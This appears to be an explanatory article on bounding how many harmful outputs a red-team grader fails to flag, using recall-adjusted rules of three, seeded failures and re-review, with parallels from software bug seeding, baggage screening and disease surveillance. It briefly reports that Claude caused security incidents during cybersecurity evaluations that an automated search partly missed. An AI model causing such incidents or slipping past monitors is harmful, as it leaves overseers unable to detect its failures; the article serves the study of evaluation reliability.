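# Estimating how many failures a red-team grader misses, by seeding known failures and re-reviewing outputs judged safe

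## The grader behind a red-team result with no failures

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to find the harmful things it will do. The attackers, who may be people or other AI models, send prompts designed to draw out behaviour that the developer forbids, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. A red-team campaign consists of many attempts, often thousands, and a person or an automated grader has to judge the output of each one.

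Red-teamers usually summarise a campaign by its attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. The grader is whatever does the judging, which may be a classifier trained for the purpose, a general language model prompted with a list of criteria, or a person. Papers also call it the judge or the evaluator. A flag is the grader's verdict that an output is a failure. A failure is an output that is harmful under the campaign's written criteria, whether or not the grader flags it. The paper's notation separates the two by defining an ideal "oracle" standard that determines which outputs are failures, and treating the grader as an imperfect substitute for it. Red-teamers generally see only the grader's verdicts, although they want to know the oracle's.

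Machines do much of this grading. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) explains that manual review is often impractical at the volume and variety of responses that an automated campaign generates, so the grader's labels serve as proxies for a ground truth that nobody has. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its search for security incidents that Claude had caused during cybersecurity evaluations. The initial scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, which would take a person about 2,350 hours to read at one minute each, more than a working year. Anthropic relied on an automated search by an AI agent, and that search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a further incident in it. They then widened the search to roughly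 481 million transcripts.

Suppose a campaign of n attempts ends with no confirmed failures. People check only the outputs the grader flags, and either it flagged nothing or the checkers rejected every flag as a false alarm. This clean result shows only that no output was both flagged and confirmed as a failure. Nobody has read the outputs the grader passed, which are nearly all the outputs in such a campaign.

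### Recall, precision, elusion and attack success

Four rates, all calculated from one table, describe how a grader's verdicts relate to the truth. In this invented example, 40 of 3,000 attempts produced a failure.

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader flags the output | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Grader passes the output | 20 | 2,930 | 2,950 |
| Total | 40 | 2,960 | 3,000 |

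Recall is the share of true failures that the grader flags, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers often call it the true-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The elusion rate is the share of outputs judged safe that are failures, here 20 of 2,950, or 0.68%.

The measured attack success rate depends on whether people check the grader's flags. The grader flags 50 of 3,000 attempts, or 1.7%. After people remove the false alarms, 20 flags remain, or 0.67%. The true failure rate is 1.3%, since 40 of the attempts produced a failure. The raw figure is therefore too high and the checked figure is too low.

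A low elusion rate doesn't show that a grader is good, because the rate also falls when failures are rarer. If failures were ten times rarer and the grader still caught half of them, the elusion rate would drop to about 0.07%. Overall agreement with human labels can also be high when a grader misses many failures. The grader in the table agrees with the truth on 98.3% of outputs because almost all outputs are harmless and it passes nearly all of those. Real graders can also miss many failures. The automated evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labellers on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. One classifier tested in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) missed 21 of 48 successes that people had labelled.

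When a red-team result shows no failures, the grader flagged none, but it could have passed almost any number of them as safe.

### The bound for a perfect grader

Suppose first that the grader misses no failures. Let θ be the failure rate this attack method would show over unlimited attempts, and treat the campaign's n attempts as independent draws from them. Each attempt produces no failure with probability 1 − θ, so the whole campaign produces no failures with probability (1 − θ)^n.

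If θ were 1%, a campaign of 3,000 attempts would essentially never come out clean. If θ were 0.01%, it would come out clean about 74% of the time. Somewhere between those values lies the largest θ that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible, and the convention is to put the line where a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Solving for θ gives the exact bound, θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a version that fits in the head, take logarithms of both sides:

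n · ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 3 comes only from choosing a 5% chance of error. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as −ln(α)/n, where α is the tolerated chance of error. For 99% confidence, the formula is 4.6/n.

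A 95% bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, a campaign would find no failures less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the campaign.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. No harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur also warns that the attempts have to be roughly independent, and prompts written from a shared template are not. If prompts come in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number of attempts falls by nearly half.

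Everything so far depends on the grader having a recall of 1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes a similar assumption for its pre-release bound, that the auditing procedure has perfect recall for any new type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but it does so explicitly, so readers can at least dispute it.

### The bound for a grader of known recall

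Now let the grader flag a true failure with probability r. An attempt adds a confirmed failure to the count only if it produces a failure and the grader flags it, which happens with probability θ · r. False alarms play no part, because a person checks every flag and rejects the mistaken ones. The chance of a clean result becomes (1 − θr)^n, and setting it to 0.05 as before gives

θ = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / r ≈ 3/(n · r)

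The grader's recall works as a discount on the number of attempts. A campaign of 3,000 attempts with a recall of 0.5 supports the same bound as 1,500 attempts with a perfect grader. This is what the discount does to a clean result from 3,000 attempts:

| Recall | Upper bound on the true failure rate | Expected failures in 3,000 attempts at that rate | Attempts needed for a bound of 0.10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
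| 1 | 0.10% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 6 | 6,000 |
| 0.06 | 1.7% | 50 | 50,000 |

A recall of 0.9 barely changes the result, but a recall of 0.06 changes it greatly. You can check the last row by hand. If 50 of the 3,000 outputs are failures and the grader catches each with a probability of 6%, the chance that it misses all 50 is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, close to the 5% used to set the bound.

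This calculation requires people to check the grader's flags. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models that scan transcripts for defects in the tests themselves. Ruling out a defect rate of 5% after finding no defects takes 59 transcripts if the model catches every defect, about 75 if its recall is 0.8 and about 120 if its recall is 0.5. Those numbers hold only because people verify every apparent defect. Without verification, Mohl and colleagues note, the sample would have to be much larger, and the exercise could not establish a defect rate below the model's false-positive rate.

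Medical reviewers reached a similar position earlier. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends judging any claim that a trial saw no serious adverse effects by how thorough the detection methods were, and by how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients and leaves out the thoroughness of detection, which recall measures.

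Kaur defines the harm rate as the rate under whatever scoring rule is in use, so the 0.57% upper bound from 520 prompts with no recorded failures applies only to harm as scored by that rule. If the rule detects half of the true failures, the upper bound on the true rate is 1.1%.

### Why a clean result carries no information about its own grader

The probability of a clean result, (1 − θr)^n, depends on θ and r only through their product. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, paired with a perfect grader, yields one confirmed failure per 10,000 attempts on average. So does a model that fails once in 100 attempts, paired with a grader that catches one failure in 100. Either pair produces a clean result after 3,000 attempts about 74% of the time. Running more attempts does not help to tell the pairs apart, because their probabilities of a clean result are equal at every n.

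Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation, and an automatic gate that was supposed to fail bad conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations the gate failed none, but human review of the same 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as trouble with the step at which a customer confirms an order. The gate responded only to breakdowns (the agent crashed or sent no reply) and to a few hard-coded checks. A language model attached to the system noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in another set, but those notes were not connected to the gate. The recall that matters is therefore that of the whole path from output to recorded verdict, which can be far below the language model's own recall.

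The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, is the standard way to estimate a true rate from the rate an imperfect test flags. When people have removed all the false alarms, it reduces to the flagged rate divided by recall, so a flagged rate of zero gives an estimate of zero for any positive recall. A zero can still give a usable upper bound, 3/(n · r) for n graded outputs and recall r, provided that someone has shown r to be above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone given a 0% rate cannot bound the true rate at all without independent human data, which is right when recall is unknown but too strong as a general statement. Nobody could show that this gate's recall was above zero, because it caught 0 of 23 confirmed defects. That result is compatible with any recall from zero to about 13%, and at zero recall the bound is infinite.

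### Seeding and re-review

Seeding gives an estimate of the missing r, the grader's recall. Evaluators place outputs that people have confirmed as failures among the outputs awaiting a verdict, then count how many the grader flags. If it flags 80 of 100 seeds, the estimated recall is 0.8, and the bound for 3,000 clean attempts rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. Kaur asks for a broader check, a "positive control", in which evaluators run the entire attack procedure against a reference model known to have the harmful capability and report how often the procedure elicits it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report this rate. Seeding takes less work because it tests only the grader, but it assumes that the grader catches real failures as often as it catches seeds. This is doubtful because the seeds are failures that people have already found, and the ones still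 among the passed outputs may be of a kind that nobody has thought to collect.

Re-review avoids that assumption by checking the passed outputs directly. People read a random sample of the outputs the grader judged safe, and the share that turn out to be failures estimates the elusion rate. After a clean result, any failures are among the passed outputs, so the elusion rate is practically the true failure rate, and the estimate doesn't depend on the grader's recall. The drawback is the amount of human reading. If m re-read outputs contain no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/m on the failure rate. Reading 300 outputs therefore supports a bound of 1%, ten times looser than a perfect grader would give over 3,000. Re-review gives a tighter bound than 3/(n · r) once m exceeds n · r. For 3,000 attempts and a recall of 0.9, that means reading more than 2,700 outputs, which few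 people would do. At a recall of 0.06, it means reading more than 180.

Human reviewers also miss failures. Mohl and colleagues assumed a conservative human recall of 0.8 when planning their samples, which would raise the bound from 3/m to 3/(0.8 · m). A re-review that finds no missed failures still needs an upper bound on the miss rate. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, people audited equal numbers of the grader's "attack succeeded" and "attack failed" verdicts, covering 18% of the final evaluation cases. They overturned none of the "attack failed" verdicts, but the paper cautions that this does not mean the unaudited verdicts are free of errors.

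## Planted faults in radar, software and baggage screening, 1950s to 2010s

Seeding is much older than red teaming of AI systems. In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers and radar stations for detecting enemy bombers. An operator could spend eight hours at a radar screen waiting for a rare event such as an unidentified aircraft, so SAGE occasionally put false aircraft on the screens.

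At the start of the 1970s, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed testing programmers with planted errors, much as radar operators were tested with artificial events. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, he wrote that tests had shown operators needed some of these events to stay alert. Because the system generated the events, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing. Weinberg imagined a system that would insert random errors into a program, record where they were and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found the planted errors would then indicate the rate at which he was finding the unknown ones. Weinberg called this "bebugging". He cared mostly about motivation, because a programmer who knows his program contains hidden errors can't persuade himself that it has none. He also conceded that a real bug is harder to imitate than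 a real aircraft on a radar screen.

The false aircraft were meant to keep the operator alert and to measure the operator's performance. These purposes conflict, because an operator made more alert by the false aircraft will do better than one who never sees any.

### Mills's estimate of the bugs still in a program

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, planted bugs in software to estimate how many real ones remained. Biologists had long estimated fish populations in a similar way, by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of the next catch was marked. Mills added new bugs instead of marking existing ones. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits him with the idea and works out its statistics.

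Someone plants S bugs in a program that already contains an unknown number N of native bugs, meaning the ones its programmers made by accident. A tester who doesn't know which are which searches for a while and finds s of the planted bugs and n of the native ones. The tester has therefore found a fraction s/S of the planted bugs. If native bugs are just as easy to find, the tester should have found about the same fraction of those, so n/N = s/S. Rearranging gives the estimate:

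N = S · n / s

Suppose the tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 native ones. Since 15 is three quarters of the planted bugs, 30 is probably about three quarters of the native bugs. The estimate is 20 · 30 / 15 = 40 native bugs, 10 of them still in the program. The formula takes the number of native bugs found and divides it by the tester's recall, s/S, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does when there are no false alarms.

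The estimate can be far off even when the assumption holds. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 native bugs and 20 planted ones, and the tester finds 25 bugs in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of native bugs is exactly right. If 6 are planted, it falls to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105. The estimate can still be far off with larger numbers. With 210 native bugs and 60 planted ones, a tester who finds 60 bugs should find about 13 planted ones, but could easily find anywhere from 9 to 18. The estimate of native bugs would be 340 with 9 planted bugs found and 139 with 18.

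### When the tester finds no native bugs

If a tester finds no native bugs (n = 0), the estimate S · n / s is zero for any s above zero. It is therefore the same for a tester who found all 20 planted bugs as for one who found a single planted bug. The Air Force report also gives a modified formula that removes almost all of the estimate's bias, but it returns zero here too. A red-team campaign whose grader flags no real failures also gets an estimate of zero, whether the grader flagged many seeds or few.

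Mills added a second calculation for the claim that a program has few bugs or none. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*, a page by a software-testing company, explains the need for it. Someone could plant a single bug, find it, and announce that all the native bugs had been found as well. Under the second calculation, the tester first states a claim, such as that the program has at most k native bugs, and then keeps testing until all S planted bugs have turned up. If more than k native bugs have turned up by then, the claim is false. If k or fewer have, the confidence in the claim is

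C = S / (S + k + 1)

Mills made his proposal in internal memoranda, so the attribution of this formula to him is second-hand. To check the formula, suppose the claim is false by the smallest possible margin, so that the program has k + 1 native bugs. If all the bugs are equally easy to find, the S + k + 1 bugs turn up in random order. The tester discovers that the claim is false if all k + 1 native bugs turn up before the last planted one. This happens when the last bug found is a planted one, which has probability S / (S + k + 1). The result matches QATestLab's description of C as the probability of correctly rejecting a false assumption.

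For the claim that there are no native bugs, k is zero and the confidence is S / (S + 1). One planted bug gives 50%, 19 give 95% and 99 give 99%. Like the 95% bounds for a clean campaign, these figures are not the probability that the claim is true. The procedure is less likely to miss every native bug when there are several than when there is only one. With 20 planted bugs and two native ones, the chance that the tester finds every planted bug before either native one is 1 in 231.

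The formula requires the tester to find every planted bug, but the same reasoning works when the tester stops early. Suppose the tester stops on finding the 15th of 20 planted bugs and has found no native ones. A single native bug could fall in any of 21 places in the order of discovery, and 15 of those places come before the 15th planted bug. The confidence is therefore 15/21, or 71%.

This calculation can also be applied to a grader that scores each output by how harmful it looks. Evaluators would lower the threshold for a flag until the grader had flagged every seed, have people check all the flags, and then calculate the chance that a real failure scored below the lowest seed. With 19 seeds that chance is 5%, if real failures and seeds tend to get similar scores. However, people may have to read many false alarms, and the calculation covers only the outputs already collected, so it does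 not limit the failure rate over further attempts.

### Are planted bugs as easy to find as real ones?

Both of Mills's calculations assume that planted and native bugs are equally easy to find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* makes the same assumption in its simplest model, but remarks that it "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". There was little hard data at the time, but the general impression was that any tester would find some bugs quickly, while others were consistently hard to find.

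In an invented example, a program has 10 easy native bugs and 30 hard ones, and a tester finds 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones. Someone plants 20 easy bugs, and the tester finds 18 of them, along with 9 easy and 9 hard native bugs. The estimate is 20 · 18 / 18 = 20 native bugs, half the real number. Likewise, a grader's recall on easy seeds will be higher than its recall on the failures that matter.

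One remedy, developed in two further models in the Air Force report, is to sort bugs into categories of difficulty. If half of the 20 planted bugs are hard, the tester finds 9 of the 10 easy ones and 3 of the 10 hard ones. Separate estimates then give the correct totals of 10 easy native bugs and 30 hard ones. This works only if people can tell a bug's category once they have found it. It also doesn't help with a category that nobody thought of, and it still gives an estimate of zero for any category in which the tester found no native bugs.

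Software researchers later compared planted faults with real ones. They mainly wanted to know whether they could judge a test suite (the set of tests that programmers run on a program) by how many artificial faults it detects. Most of this work was not meant to count the remaining bugs. Seeding raises the same question about a grader.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used eight programs written in the language C. One of them, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller, and ten people had planted faults in them by hand, trying to make the faults as realistic as possible. For all eight, the researchers also generated mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a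 plus sign in place of a minus. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests for each program and measured what share of each kind of fault a suite detected. These are the averages for four of the programs:

| Program | Mutants detected | Other faults detected | Origin of the other faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 75% | 77% | Real |
| Replace | 93% | 67% | Planted by hand |
| Printtokens | 97% | 63% | Planted by hand |
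| Printtokens2 | 99% | 93% | Planted by hand |

On the program Space, the mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults. On the other seven programs, the faults planted by hand were harder to detect than the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are a reasonable substitute for real faults, and that faults planted by hand are too hard to detect and so make a test suite look worse than it is.

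The second conclusion is weaker than the first, because none of the programs had both real faults and faults planted by hand. The team that first assembled the hand-planted faults had also thrown out about 38% of the candidates because 350 or more of its tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect, so the difficulty of the remaining faults was partly the team's own choice. The Replace row may be the most useful for anyone who wants to seed a grader. The same test suites on the same program had a recall of 0.93 or 0.67, depending on who or what had made the planted faults. If those were two estimates of one grader's recall, the upper bound from 3,000 clean attempts would be 0.11% with the first and 0.15% with the second.

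A single program with 38 real faults is a small basis for trusting mutants. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code, and generated 230,000 mutants. They found the faults by searching the programs' histories for changes that a developer had marked as a bug fix. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by the one test that exposes the fault, to see whether detecting the real fault was correlated with detecting mutants.

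Just and colleagues found that 73% of the real faults were connected with mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules for making mutants. The remaining 17% had no connection with any mutant, which Just and colleagues regard as an inherent limit of the method. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program's code each suite ran.

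Papadakis, Shin and colleagues disputed that last finding in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). A bigger test suite detects more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests, and Just and colleagues had not allowed for size. When Papadakis and colleagues did, in large C and Java programs, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like real faults, so the rest dominated any overall score. Even so, the test suites that detected the most mutants were significantly better at finding real faults than random suites of the same size. Earlier results were also mixed. Namin and Kakarla reported only a weak correlation in 2011, using the same Space program and 38 faults as Andrews and colleagues.

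Mills's estimate requires tests to detect seeded and real faults at about the same rate, and a correlation between the two rates is not enough. Two test suites could detect 90% and 80% of mutants but only 30% and 20% of real faults. The mutants would rank the suites correctly, but an estimate of undetected faults based on them would be far too low. Of the comparisons here, only the one on Space compares the two detection rates directly and finds them nearly equal.

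All of these studies also relied on real faults that somebody had already found, a limitation that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. Just and colleagues started from 1,179 bug fixes and kept only the 357 whose fault they could reproduce with an existing test and separate from unrelated changes. Mills wanted to count the faults that nobody had found yet, and there is no direct way to check whether planted faults resemble those.

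### Rare targets and human attention

Airports use a scheme much like SAGE's. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine at a checkpoint adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial. Many countries require the system, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Airports use it to train screeners and monitor each one at work, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

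Psychologists have since found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target, known as the prevalence. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Other untrained searchers have missed 40% or more at a prevalence of 10% or below. This happens partly because people who seldom see a target become less willing to report one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers at low prevalence also decide more quickly that no target is present, and they raise fewer false alarms.

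Later studies found the effect of rarity even in trained radiologists and transportation security officers, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes. Targets are much rarer in their real work than in most of the experiments. North American breast screening, for example, has only three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures reflect everything that makes the jobs hard, so they can't show how many of the misses are due to rarity.

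Adding artificial targets helps people find more of the real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In one block of 250 trials, 10% contained a T. Another block had the same mix plus 50 extra trials, which added targets and gave the students feedback after they answered. The students found more of the real Ts in the block with the extra trials, without raising more false alarms. For half of the students, the extra trials were scattered through the block and all contained a T, so 25% of the trials in that block had a target. In a later version with two kinds of target and eye tracking, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the added trials and 68.0% without them.

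The benefit depended on what the added targets looked like. When people searched for both a T and an O but the added targets were always the same letter, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that the added trials didn't make people inspect more of the display, but did make them look first at shapes resembling the letter they had been shown most often, which may explain the difference. A final experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

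Seeds can therefore make a human grader look better than they would be without seeds, in two ways. The first arises when evaluators test a reader on a separate batch. Suppose half of the outputs in the batch are seeds and the reader catches 93% of them. The reader then reads 3,000 campaign outputs with no seeds, of which 1% or fewer are failures, and catches perhaps 70% of the failures, if reading text resembles searching images. If the reader finds none, the evaluators would report an upper bound of 0.11% on the failure rate when it should be 0.14%. A campaign with a clean result probably has a failure rate well below 1%, so even 70% may be too high. Mohl and colleagues' figure of 0.8 for human recall may also be too high for people who read almost nothing but harmless outputs.

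The measured recall can also mislead even if the seeds stay in the stream throughout. The reader gets better at catching failures that resemble the seeds, which raises the measured recall. If Becker and colleagues' result carries over, the reader still misses other kinds of failure at the old rate. Keeping seeds in the stream may well be a better way to run the review, since it makes people more likely to catch some failures. But the measured recall applies only to review with seeds in the stream, and to failures like the seeds.

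Evaluators can reduce the first problem by keeping seeds rare, but this makes the measurement less precise. If seeds are kept to 1% of outputs, a reader who reviews 3,000 outputs will see only about 30 seeds, and would have to review 10,000 to see 100. A language model that grades each output in a separate call avoids this tradeoff because it has no memory of earlier harmless outputs, but the people who re-read the outputs it passed still face it.

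## Missed cases in medical testing and legal document review, 1978 to 2010s

Doctors can't give patients a disease to see whether a test will find it, so they have had to estimate how many cases a test misses from the patients they already have. Lawyers who use software to sort documents have much the same problem. Both professions learned to check a sample of the patients who tested negative or the documents the software marked irrelevant, just as re-review checks outputs that a grader judged safe.

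### From the apparent rate to the true rate

Epidemiologists call the share of positive results from a screening test the apparent prevalence. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that this share is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and gave the correction. The correction uses the test's recall, r, and its specificity, c, which is the share of healthy people who test negative. A grader's specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes.

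Positive results come from sick people whom the test detects and healthy people whom it flags by mistake. If θ is the true rate of the disease and p is the apparent rate, then

p = θ · r + (1 − θ) · (1 − c)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (r + c − 1)

Suppose a test has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and 85 of 1,000 people test positive. The apparent rate is 8.5%, but the formula gives 0.035 / 0.85, or 4.1%, so about 41 people have the disease. The test detects 37 of them and also flags 48 of the 959 healthy people, which accounts for the 85 positives.

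The apparent rate is too high here because false alarms outnumber missed cases. For this test, that happens whenever fewer than a third of the people have the disease. The unchecked attack success rate in the earlier example of 3,000 attempts was too high for the same reason.

When the disease is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the test's specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.0%. At 0.91 it would be negative. Ausvet warns users of its online calculator for vets, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, that a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the recall and specificity they assumed. The formula also fails if r + c = 1, because the test's results then carry no information about the disease. This would happen, for example, if a test flagged 30% of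 sick people and 30% of healthy people.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language-model graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with newer estimators that can be more precise. Once people have checked every flag, the formula simplifies to p / r, and the remaining difficulty is finding r.

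### Showing that a herd is free of disease

A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of an infection, and its evidence is a set of negative tests. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe this task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence" in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

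The vets first choose a design prevalence, which is the lowest rate of infection that they want the survey to be able to detect. They then ask how likely the survey would be to miss the infection at that rate. If the herd is large, the calculation is the one for a clean red-team campaign, with animals in place of attempts. For a 5% chance of missing the infection, the sample size is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θr) ≈ 3 / (θ · r)

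AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* also rearranges the formula to give the prevalence that n negative tests can rule out. According to Meletis and colleagues, early veterinary work on sample sizes assumed a perfect test. Later work allowed for test errors. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) gave formulas that do this, with a computer program to do the arithmetic.

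In 2019 a team in Timor-Leste designed a survey to show that the island of Atauro was free of African swine fever. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* lists the team's assumptions: a population of 5,000, a test recall of 0.98 and a design prevalence of 10%. The calculation called for only 29 random samples, all negative. Ruling out a prevalence of 1% would have required about 300.

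A design prevalence as high as 10% can make sense for an infectious disease. Vets set it at a level the infection would reach if it were present at all, and *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a guide from APHIS, the animal health service of the US Department of Agriculture, tells them to use what they know about how the disease spreads. Once a survey has ruled out 10%, they can argue that the herd is free of the disease, because an infected herd would not stay at 1% for long. Jailbreaks don't spread from one to another, so a model can keep failing once in 5,000 attempts indefinitely. A red-team campaign that finds no failures and rules out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore does not rule out any lower rate.

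The recall in the formula has to cover the whole procedure. APHIS counts errors in collecting, handling and shipping a specimen, as well as in the laboratory and in reading the result. Vets usually treat specificity as perfect, because they investigate any positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. APHIS points out that a procedure strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms will also reject some true cases. The people who check a grader's flags can also reject true failures. If the grader catches 80% of failures and the checkers accept 90% of the true ones it flags, the recall in the bound should be 0.72.

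Vets who can't confirm every positive test can instead allow for a few. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a version of Cameron and Baldock's method that gives a cut-point, the most positive tests a survey can return while still supporting the claim that prevalence is below the design level. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* stresses, however, that a positive result in a survey designed to return none doesn't show that prevalence is above the threshold. Likewise, a red team that finds one failure in 3,000 attempts hasn't shown that the failure rate is above 0.1%.

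#### Small herds

In a small herd, each healthy animal that the vets test and set aside makes the next one more likely to be infected, so they need fewer samples. Suppose D of the herd's N animals are infected and the vets test n of them. Each infected animal has a probability of about n/N of being in the sample, and a probability of r · n/N of being in the sample and testing positive. The vets miss all D with probability

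(1 − r · n/N)^D

Setting this to 5% gives n = (N/r) · (1 − 0.05^(1/D)). With 10 infected animals in a herd of 200 and a test with a recall of 0.86, n is 60. APHIS gets 59 with a more refined formula that Cannon published in 2001. For 10 infected animals in a herd of 1,000, APHIS gets 300, also 30% of the herd. If the vets fix the prevalence at 10% instead of the number of infected animals, n is 33 for herds of both 1,000 and 100,000.

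Even if the vets test the whole herd (n = N), they miss every infected animal with probability (1 − r)^D. If four animals were infected and recall were 0.5, they would miss all four 6% of the time, so they couldn't rule out four infected animals. Green's calculator, described in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, returns an error message in such cases.

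A red-team campaign in which the grader reads every output is like a herd in which every animal is tested. If the grader's recall is 0.5 and it flags none of 3,000 outputs, the herd formula rules out five or more failures among them, but not four. The earlier bound of 0.20%, or six expected failures in 3,000, is looser because it covers all the attempts the red team could have made, including the ones it didn't. With a perfect grader, a clean result would mean that the 3,000 outputs contain no failures, but the bound on the failure rate for all possible attempts would still be 0.10%.

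#### How likely is it that the herd is free?

To get the probability that a herd is free of an infection, vets combine the survey's result with an estimate of how likely the infection was beforehand. If that probability is q and the survey would detect the infection with probability S, the formula from AusVet is

probability of freedom = (1 − q) / (1 − q · S)

If S is 0.95, an all-negative survey gives a 95% probability of freedom when q is 0.5, but only 69% when the vets had good reason to expect the infection and put q at 0.9. Likewise, someone who was 90% sure that a model failed at least once in 1,000 attempts should still be about 31% sure after a campaign that found no failures but had a 95% chance of detecting such a rate.

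### Verification bias

All of these calculations need the test's recall, which medical studies often get wrong. Doctors seldom biopsy someone whose scan looks normal, so they know much more about how many positive results are correct than about how many negative ones are. A study that counts only biopsied patients will include too few of the missed cases. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

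Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme of 500 patients:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Cancer rate among biopsies | 67% | 12.5% |
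| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, so the naive recall is 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that untested patients have cancer at the same rate as tested patients with the same scan result. That gives 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, for a recall of 67/117, or 57%.

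In the terms used for graders, the correction is

recall = (precision · flagged) / (precision · flagged + elusion rate · passed)

where "flagged" and "passed" are the numbers of outputs that the grader flagged and passed. If people check only the flags, they learn the precision. They don't learn the elusion rate, and without it recall could be anything above zero.

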